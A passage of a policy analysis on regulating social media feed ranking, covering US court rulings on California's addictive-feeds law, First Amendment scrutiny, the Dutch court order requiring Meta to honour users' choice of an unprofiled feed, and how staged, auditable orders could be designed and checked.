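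NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, brought the first challenge. In December 2024, Judge Edward Davila of the US District Court for the Northern District of California blocked some parts of the law but let the feed rules stand (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2024). In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, mostly agreed in an opinion written by Nelson (2025), *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta*. The court reasoned that feeds range from expressing a platform's own message to merely reflecting what users seem to like, so each company's system needed a separate examination.

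Google, Meta and TikTok then sued individually, and in August 2026 the US District Court for the Northern District of California denied them preliminary injunctions. In the *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Davila called a personalised feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". The companies argued that their staff made expressive choices, such as deciding to maximise engagement. Davila answered that choosing a goal is different from choosing a message. When TikTok shows someone cat videos, for example, its managers aren't expressing approval of cats.

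The ruling also separated moderation from personalisation. Each company first filters posts by its own written standards, then ranks the rest by predicted reactions. In Davila's view, only the filtering involves a moral judgment. Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, expects other states to use this distinction as a template. If the distinction holds, a cap on the points a post gets for predicted replies could avoid the First Amendment's strictest tests, because it would limit only the ranking stage.

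Oddly, American regulators would have more freedom to deal with accidental political bias than with the deliberate kind that worries critics most, because an owner who deliberately boosts one party is making the sort of judgment that *Moody* protects, while a company whose feed favors one party only as a by-product of maximizing clicks is not.

In *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Calvert (2026) argues that programmers make an editorial choice when they build a system to show people what should interest them. Calvert adds that the platforms' moral judgments appear in the same main feeds as their predictions, which makes the line between the two hard to draw. This is a serious objection to treating a whole feed as unprotected, but it has less force against a rule that changes one ranking weight and leaves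 the company's standards alone.

A ranking rule could also violate users' First Amendment rights. Mackey (2026), in *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*, sets out the argument of EFF, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Wikimedia Foundation that the law stops teenagers from receiving other people's lawful speech. Adults have at least as strong a claim, so a rule that dictated their feeds would face the same objection even if the platform's own ranking were not expressive.

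MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reports that Davila refused later in August to block the feed rules during the appeal, finding that compliance would not cause the companies irreparable harm. In September the companies asked the Ninth Circuit to block enforcement, according to MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026). MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) reports that the state replied in early October, arguing that personalised feeds are addictive and harm children. The appeals court does not seem to have ruled by early December, and its decision could overturn the distinction that all this depends on.

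### Why a rule about content faces the hardest test

Davila did not have to decide whether California's evidence of harm was good enough, because he found no protected expression to weigh it against. A state that ordered platforms to demote hostile partisan posts could not expect the same treatment, because its order would apply to posts based on their content and would replace each platform's judgment about them with the government's.

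American courts apply strict scrutiny to such rules. The government must prove that it has a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would protect that interest. Courts apply this test because they distrust officials' motives, so they would be especially suspicious of an order about political speech just before a vote.

A rule that demotes posts insulting a party but not posts praising it may also discriminate by viewpoint. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on registering disparaging trademarks, and the justices treated a rule against giving offence as viewpoint discrimination.

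*Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) shows how much proof strict scrutiny demands. California had banned the sale of violent video games to minors, citing psychological studies that linked the games to aggression. The Supreme Court required a "direct causal link" between the games and harm to minors, and held that "ambiguous proof will not suffice". Most of the studies showed only correlation, and the state's expert conceded that the games' effects were about as large as those of violence on television. The court refused to defer to the legislature's prediction, although it had deferred in a case about cable television, because the cable rules had not depended on content.

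The evidence on feeds is better than California's was in *Brown*, because Piccardi and colleagues assigned people at random and moved the kind of posts that the draft order covers. But they measured feelings toward the other party, and when Voelkel and colleagues warmed Americans' feelings by similar amounts, support for anti-democratic candidates and political violence did not fall. A state could therefore prove that ranking slightly cools those feelings, which a court is unlikely to call a compelling problem, but not that it damages elections. The order would also leave television and campaign rallies free to spread hostility, as California's law left violent television alone.

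The state would also have to explain why a milder measure wouldn't be enough. In the NetChoice case, the Ninth Circuit struck down the SB 976 provision that let parents turn off the display of like counts. EPIC, a privacy group that supports the law, reports that the court considered the provision content-based and said the state could encourage voluntary filters instead. A platform could just as easily offer a filter for partisan attacks.

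A speech restriction can survive strict scrutiny without a controlled study of its effects. In *Burson v. Freeman* (1992), the Supreme Court upheld a Tennessee ban on campaigning within 100 feet of a polling station. The plurality relied on a long history of voter intimidation and on common sense. But that ban covered only a small area on voting day, and people could still campaign everywhere else. A six-week order covering a country's main feeds would affect far more speech and would have no such history to support it.

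A content-neutral rule faces intermediate scrutiny at most. The government must then show an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and courts accept reasonable predictions that rest on substantial evidence. This standard makes a cap on reply weights easier to justify, but the cap's stated purpose matters. In *Moody*, the majority said that Texas's aim of changing the mix of views would fail even this easier test. A cap adopted "to make politics less hostile" might fail for the same reason, while one adopted to give users control over their own feeds would be easier to defend.

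The Supreme Court also did not endorse political manipulation of feeds as a reason for regulation. In January 2025 it upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or close it in the United States, but it based its decision on the threat to Americans' data. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that the court was right not to endorse the aim of preventing "covert manipulation of content".

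### Acting on risk or waiting for proof

Amy Orben and Nathan Matias (2025) argue in *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* that research is too slow to hold technology companies to account. Companies change their products constantly and leave much of the safety research to outside scientists, who have less money and limited data. If governments wait for firm causal proof, the product will often have changed before the proof arrives, as happened with Gauthier's experiment on X.

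Orben and Matias recommend borrowing methods from fields such as environmental toxicology. The public could report suspected harms to open registries, researchers could test remedies while still studying the harm, and policymakers could agree on the minimum evidence that justifies action. Testing remedies early works well for political ranking, and Stray's five new feeds are an example. Registries work less well, because people can report a disturbing run of videos but will hardly notice that they have become 2 degrees colder towards the other party.

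Campaigners want faster action. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, says it is time to "stop tinkering around the edges" and calls for binding rules on design. Dittmer cites two Amnesty International studies of how TikTok's feed can lead children who watch mental health videos towards depressive and suicidal content. This risk is a strong reason to act on such feeds before scientists agree on the size of the effect, because the possible harm is a child's death. The reasoning applies only partly to political hostility, where the harm is more diffuse and the speech more valuable.

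Under Article 70 of the DSA, the Commission can impose temporary measures before it has proved a breach, if it has initial evidence of one and users face an urgent risk of serious damage. It came close to doing so in April 2024, when TikTok launched a version of its app in France and Spain that rewarded people with points for watching videos, without assessing the risks beforehand. The Commission threatened to suspend the scheme, TikTok withdrew it within days, and in August TikTok promised never to bring it back to the EU. Nobody had proved that the points were addictive, but stopping the scheme didn't restrict anyone's speech.

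Withrow and Weissmann also point out that a well-meant change can backfire. In the Meta experiments, people who moved to a chronological feed became more likely to click on partisan news. In the study of people who left Facebook or Instagram, some became more polarized on issues. If officials are allowed to act on ambiguous studies, they can usually find one that supports restricting their opponents.

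Each side is right about some rules. Waiting for proof has a serious drawback, because a company can run an untested feed on a whole country while demanding proof from its critics. But the comparison with toxicology fails when a rule restricts opinions. A mistaken ban on a harmless chemical loses manufacturers money, but if a government demotes harmless political posts, voters miss arguments before an election and can't get them back afterward. A regulator can reasonably act on plausible risk when the rule ignores what posts say, users can opt out, and the rule is easy to reverse. A rule should need more proof the further it is from meeting those conditions.

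### Matching the evidence to the rule

The table is a synthesis of the rulings and experiments discussed so far. No court has adopted it as a standard.

| Order | Evidence that should be enough | Main legal obstacle | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of weights, experiments and amplification | A plausible risk that outsiders cannot check | EU: trade secrets. US: limits on compelled speech | Evidence available |
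| Choice of another feed | Evidence that the present feed differs from what users want | EU: few. US: open, but weaker if the platform keeps its own feed | Evidence available for X, thinner elsewhere |
| A different default | Randomised trials showing a benefit on a stated outcome, with tolerable side effects | EU: necessity. US: whether the feed is expression, and users' right to receive speech | Some evidence for new users of X, little for existing ones |
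| Demotion of hostile partisan posts | Repeated trials linking the posts to serious electoral harm, and proof that milder measures fail | EU: free expression and necessity. US: strict scrutiny | Evidence missing |

Even disclosure requirements face legal limits in the United States. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that made platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism, because it forced them to speak about controversial subjects. A requirement to publish how much weight a ranking algorithm gives to replies is more likely to survive, since platforms would be reporting a number.

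The two legal systems may differ most in their defaults. The Commission can point to foreseeable harm and ask a company to justify keeping its current feed. An American state might need almost no proof if the Ninth Circuit agrees with Davila, but a great deal if it sides with the platforms.

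## Writing the order, checking compliance and limiting abuse

A regulator with enough evidence to act still has to write an order that a company can follow and an outsider can check. The order can prescribe a design, for example by banning the algorithm from ranking posts higher because they are likely to get replies, or an outcome, such as a limit of 8 hostile political posts in every 100 shown. A design order is easier to check, but a company can obey it and do the same harm another way. An outcome order prevents that, but somebody has to decide which posts are hostile, so officials would again be judging opinions.

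Meta's August 2026 settlement with 51 US states and other jurisdictions over harm to teenagers includes both design and outcome rules (PPC Land, *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*, 2026). The design rule requires Meta to offer teenagers a chronological feed. The outcome rule requires that, if Meta uses commercially available age checks, it mistake no more than 10 per cent of 16- and 17-year-olds for adults. An outcome rule is sensible for age checks because a testing firm can find out how old someone is, but nobody can establish as objectively that a political post is hostile. An order about political ranking should therefore prescribe a design, and the regulator should measure outcomes to decide whether to keep it.

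### The Dutch order against Meta

In September 2025 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta under the DSA's rules on alternatives to profiled feeds. The group complained that the unprofiled feeds on Facebook and Instagram were hard to find, and that the apps put people back on the profiled feed whenever they opened a new session or moved to another section (Fabbri 2026, *Ineffective by design*). The Netherlands was to elect a parliament on 29 October, so the group used summary proceedings, a fast procedure that leads to a provisional ruling.

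On 2 October the Amsterdam District Court ruled for Bits of Freedom and ordered Meta to keep a user's choice of an unprofiled feed when the user changed section or closed and reopened the app. Meta also had to make that choice "directly and easily accessible" on a list of named screens, including Facebook's home page and the Reels video sections of both services. The judge reasoned that someone who has deliberately chosen a feed does not cancel the choice by tapping on another part of the app, and that having to choose repeatedly leads to "choice fatigue". Meta had two weeks to comply or owe €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. The order protected only Dutch users (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*).

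Meta argued that any measures should end with the election, four weeks away, and also that it needed six to twelve months to make the changes. As Fabbri observes, accepting both arguments would have meant that Meta never had to comply. On 28 October, the day before the vote, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) suspended enforcement until 31 December. Meta had asked for another month. The apps were therefore still unchanged when the Dutch voted. Meta changed them on 6 January 2026, about three months after the original ruling and much sooner than it had estimated.

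The day before the appeal hearing, Meta withdrew its objections to the finding that it had broken the DSA, although it still plans to contest that finding in full proceedings. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's ruling of 10 March 2026, *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), therefore dealt mainly with urgency and penalties. The court held that stopping a continuing breach remains urgent after an election. It doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, though Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. It also rejected the group's complaint that Instagram users would not understand the small "v" beside "For You", reasoning that the symbol is a common sign for a drop-down menu.

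Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly but will not reassess the facts. The court does not seem to have ruled as of early December 2026. If Meta wins, it may restore the old version for Dutch users.

### What made the order checkable

Anyone with a phone can test compliance with the main Dutch order by choosing the unprofiled feed, opening Reels, closing the app, reopening it and seeing which feed appears. The Commission's demands in its July 2026 case against Meta are much harder to test. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) names personalised recommendations among the features at fault. According to Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), the Commission wants a "less engagement-oriented" recommender system. Checking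 that would first require agreement on how to measure engagement orientation and how large a reduction would be enough. The finding is provisional, so the Commission can still be more precise in a final decision.

Even the Dutch order took months to check. Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026, in Dutch) describes how the group worked out in advance what compliance could look like and then tested the apps repeatedly. Meta released the changes in phases, and two months after many users had received them, at least 4 per cent still had the old version. Meta also regularly shows different groups different versions of a screen to see which works better, so when testers saw something odd, they couldn't tell whether it was an experiment, a bug or a breach. By August the group thought Meta was complying with every part of the order, but the two sides were still discussing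 whether it had done so on time.

If the 4 per cent who were still waiting meant that Meta had not complied fully, the penalty would have run from 1 January to mid-March, or about 74 days, and reached €7.4 million. Under the original cap it would have stopped growing after 50 days. Even €10 million is less than Meta earns from advertising in half an hour, based on its advertising revenue of $59 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

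A better order would require the company to report which users have which version and when the rest will get the change. It would ban experiments on the screens the order covers until everyone has the change. It would also set out the steps for testing compliance, so that both sides know in advance what counts as a failure.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, has since gone further than the Dutch court. Its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), adopted on 17 September, advise platforms to present feed options equally, avoid nudging people towards the profiled one and honour their choice. They add that platforms should stop collecting and processing personal data for profiling while the unprofiled feed is on. A tester cannot check this, because an app could show a chronological feed and still build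 the profile, so a privacy regulator would have to inspect the company's systems.

The American settlement is more specific about equal presentation. A "reasonably accessible" setting must be no more than three gestures away and visible without scrolling. Meta must ask new teenage users within ten days whether they want the chronological feed, and ask again every 90 days unless they turn the reminders off. It must not preselect or favour either answer. A European regulator could turn the Board's advice into an order by copying this wording.

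Bits of Freedom also complained that the apps lost essential functions when someone chose the unprofiled feed. The appeal judges set this point aside because the group had not attached a claim to it. If an order covers only the switch between feeds, a company can make the unprofiled feed unpleasant to use, so orders should also require both feeds to have the same functions.

### An order in stages

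A rule that changes everyone's ranking is riskier than one that adds a switch, because its effects are uncertain. A regulator can reduce the risk by introducing the change in stages, measuring its effects and letting the order lapse if it doesn't work. No regulator seems to have issued such an order for a feed, but most of the parts of one have already been proposed or tried.

| Part of the order | Example | Who has proposed or used it |
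|---|---|---|
| Mandatory holdout group | A random 1 per cent of users keep the old ranking | *Better Feeds* proposes holdouts of at least a year; Twitter kept one for years |
| Preregistered outcomes | Ratings of opposing voters, untrustworthy posts, users' reported experience | Academics in the 2020 Meta experiments registered their plans |
| Independent analyst | A university team that the company pays but cannot dismiss | *Better Feeds* proposes an outside audit; the Meta settlement requires one |
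| Stopping rule | Suspension if a side effect passes a set limit | Common in medical trials |
| Fixed review date | The order lapses after 18 months unless the regulator renews it | The Meta settlement has fixed terms of five and ten years |

Suppose the order bans a platform with 20 million users in one country from giving posts ranking points for predicted replies. For the first three months, the company leaves its ranking unchanged and keeps the logs, while the analyst surveys users and publishes a list of the outcomes to be measured. For the next three months, 200,000 randomly chosen users get the new ranking, so that a serious side effect would show up before it reached everyone. The company then applies the change to all users except a holdout group of another 200,000.

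The regulator would also have announced at the start that it would not keep the rule for an effect below 0.03 SD. If the analyst surveys 20,000 people in each group, before and after, the margin of error is about 0.012 SD. An estimated effect of 0.01 SD would then have a plausible range from roughly zero to 0.022 SD, so the order would lapse. An estimate of 0.045 SD would justify renewal if the side effects were acceptable. With an estimate of 0.03 SD, the regulator could extend the test only once. Otherwise, a temporary order could become permanent without ever passing the test.

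The stopping rule has to limit how often anyone checks the results. If a regulator tested the results five times at the usual 5 per cent threshold, it would have about a 14 per cent chance of at least one false alarm if the ranking had no effect. Medical researchers deal with this by fixing the number of checks in advance and requiring stronger evidence at the early ones. The limits on side effects can be simpler. For example, the order could be suspended if the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by a quarter.

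Comparing users with a holdout group would understate the benefit if politicians wrote calmer posts after the change, because people in the holdout would see those posts too. To detect this effect, the analyst could compare politicians' posts before and after the change with those in a similar country that has no order. The company could also spoil the test by making other changes to only one group's ranking, so the order should require it to report every change and the groups affected.

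Another objection is that the regulator would knowingly leave 200,000 people with a feed it suspects is harmful. That is easier to defend when the suspected harm is a small and uncertain effect on political hostility than when it is a risk to children's lives, especially if people in the holdout can still switch feeds. Without a holdout, the regulator would impose a rule on 20 million people with no reliable way to find out whether it worked.

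The choice of analyst matters as much as the statistics. Under the Meta settlement, the company and a committee of attorneys general choose the auditor together, and Meta pays. The auditor can see raw data and internal documents. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the auditor's recommendations are mostly non-binding, although Meta must draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, quoted in the article, expects the auditor's reports to stay confidential, leaving parents unable to judge the platform's safety. The public will get only summaries. Confidentiality would be a bigger problem for an order about politics, because parties that lost reach would suspect the analyst of bias. The analyst should publish the code and the averages for each group.

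### How an order fails and how to notice

Few people may use an alternative feed because the setting is hard to find or because they dislike the feed. To tell which, the regulator can ask 500 randomly chosen users to switch feeds and record how many manage it within a minute. If only 150 succeed, the setting is the problem, but if 450 succeed and most later switch back, the problem is the feed. The Commission has begun to look for this kind of information. Fabbri reports that in August 2025 it invited bids for a study of how users interact with recommender systems, including how often they choose a feed that isn't based on profiling.

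Software that labels posts can fail some groups much more than others. Maarten Sap and colleagues showed in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019) that models trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans as offensive compared with tweets by others. An overall error rate can hide such a gap. If a minority writes a tenth of all posts, and software wrongly flags 12 per cent of its posts but 4.2 per cent of the majority's, the overall rate is still only 5 per cent. The software may also wrongly flag dissent, because a protester who accuses the police of murder may use the same words as someone making a threat. An order that relies on such software should require error rates for each language community and political camp, based on posts that people have checked by hand, and let authors see and appeal a demotion.

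Creators will look for ways around whatever the order rewards. The Meta settlement limited teenagers to two hours a day by default but exempted videos of at least 22 minutes. The lawyers who drafted it expected creators to exploit the exemption, so they excluded compilations of shorter clips and videos padded with silence or a still image. A bridging rule would need similar care, because a campaign could pay people to pose as opponents and like its posts. Auditors might detect this by looking for accounts that like the other side's posts only when they come from one campaign.

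A company can also meet a target while the problem continues. The two-hour limit on teenagers' time excludes messaging and long videos, so a teenager could spend five hours in the app and still be within the limit. Arturo Béjar, a former child safety leader at Meta who testified against the company, told Bansal and Hendrix that the level of harm "must be independently measured" rather than reported by Meta. EPIC adds that many of the settlement's requirements overlap with features that Meta already claimed to offer and that had fallen short.

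A limit on hostile posts could fail in the same way. Suppose 12 of every 100 political posts in a feed are hostile and the software detects 10 of them. After the order, people switch to coded insults, and the software detects only 5. The company would truthfully report that detected hostility had halved, while users still saw 12 hostile posts in every 100. Having people label a fresh random sample of posts each month would reveal the problem, and so would a survey that found no change in how users feel about their political opponents.

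### Governments that steer the feed

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since 1 March 2022, contain several provisions that a European campaigner might welcome. Companies must let users turn off personalised recommendations, and may not design algorithms that encourage addiction or use fake accounts to manipulate trending lists. But the rules also require companies to uphold "mainstream value orientations" and to prominently display content that reflects them on home pages and trending lists. Services that can influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also oversees censorship. A user who turns off personalisation still gets a home page that must promote these values, so an off switch protects political freedom only if the government does not control what replaces the personalised feed.

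Officials in a democracy can also influence a feed without issuing an order, by privately threatening the company. Missouri, Louisiana and several individuals accused the Biden administration of doing this to suppress posts about Covid-19 and the 2020 election. They settled with the Trump administration in March 2026. The *Consent Decree* from the US District Court for the Western District of Louisiana bars three federal agencies for ten years from threatening to punish platforms unless they suppress protected speech, "including through altering their algorithms". Officials may still criticise posts and send companies information.

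The ban on informal threats is worth copying, because a private threat leaves no order for a judge to review. But the decree covers only the plaintiffs' own posts on five platforms, binds only three agencies, and lets the court do little more than order officials to withdraw a statement. An order on ranking could instead come with a public register of every request officials make to the platform, which opposition parties and journalists could inspect.

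The DSA's crisis procedure (Article 36) has other limits that would suit a ranking order. The Commission can use it only on the recommendation of the board of national regulators, and only during a serious threat to public security or health. The Commission must publish its decision, and the company chooses which measures to take. The measures can last up to three months and be extended once. The weak point is the word "crisis", because a government that is losing an election may claim there is one.

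Parliament could guard against this by banning new orders on the ranking of lawful posts in the last weeks before a vote. The ban would rule out such an order in a case like Romania's, where the alleged manipulation came to light between the two rounds of voting. But the authorities could still remove fake accounts and expose hidden payments, which were the better-documented problems there.

### American pressure on the EU

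American officials accuse the EU of the abuse that these safeguards are meant to prevent. The House Republicans who released the decision against X in January 2026 presented it as proof of censorship, and the Commission did not comment. Fabbri suspects that the Commission's secrecy comes more from habits formed in competition cases than from a need to protect real business secrets. The Commission could easily have published the decision with confidential details removed and explained the case before its critics did.

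In December 2025, weeks after the fine, the State Department also barred five Europeans from the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor. The five included Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner who helped to create the DSA, and campaigners against online hate and disinformation. The same month, the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies over the EU's treatment of American ones. By September 2026, the Justice Department had applied to support X in the EU's courts.

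Some Americans worry that European rules will change what Americans see, because companies often apply one policy worldwide. They don't have to. In response to the Dutch order, Meta changed its apps for Dutch users but not for users in the rest of the EU. A regulator can reduce this worry by limiting an order to users in its own territory.

It is hard to tell how much the pressure has slowed enforcement. In October 2025, *What a Dutch Court Ruling Against Meta Signals for Private DSA Enforcement* (Jahangir, 2025) described the Commission as cautious and presented private lawsuits as another way to make the law effective. Fabbri doubts that American threats fully explain why the Commission has issued so little guidance on recommender systems, because it has fined Apple and Meta heavily under another law, the Digital Markets Act. The Commission also lacks some of the technical knowledge it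 needs. The threats have not stopped enforcement, since the Commission brought preliminary findings against Meta in July and December 2026, but neither case concerned politics.

Lawsuits like the Dutch one do not depend on the Commission's willingness to risk a trade dispute. Meta objects that European regulators, not national courts, should decide such questions. The DSA allows private claims, but Meta has a point about consistency, because courts in the 27 member states could each require a different menu. The Commission could prevent that by issuing guidance on what Article 27 requires, using the Dutch order as a starting point.
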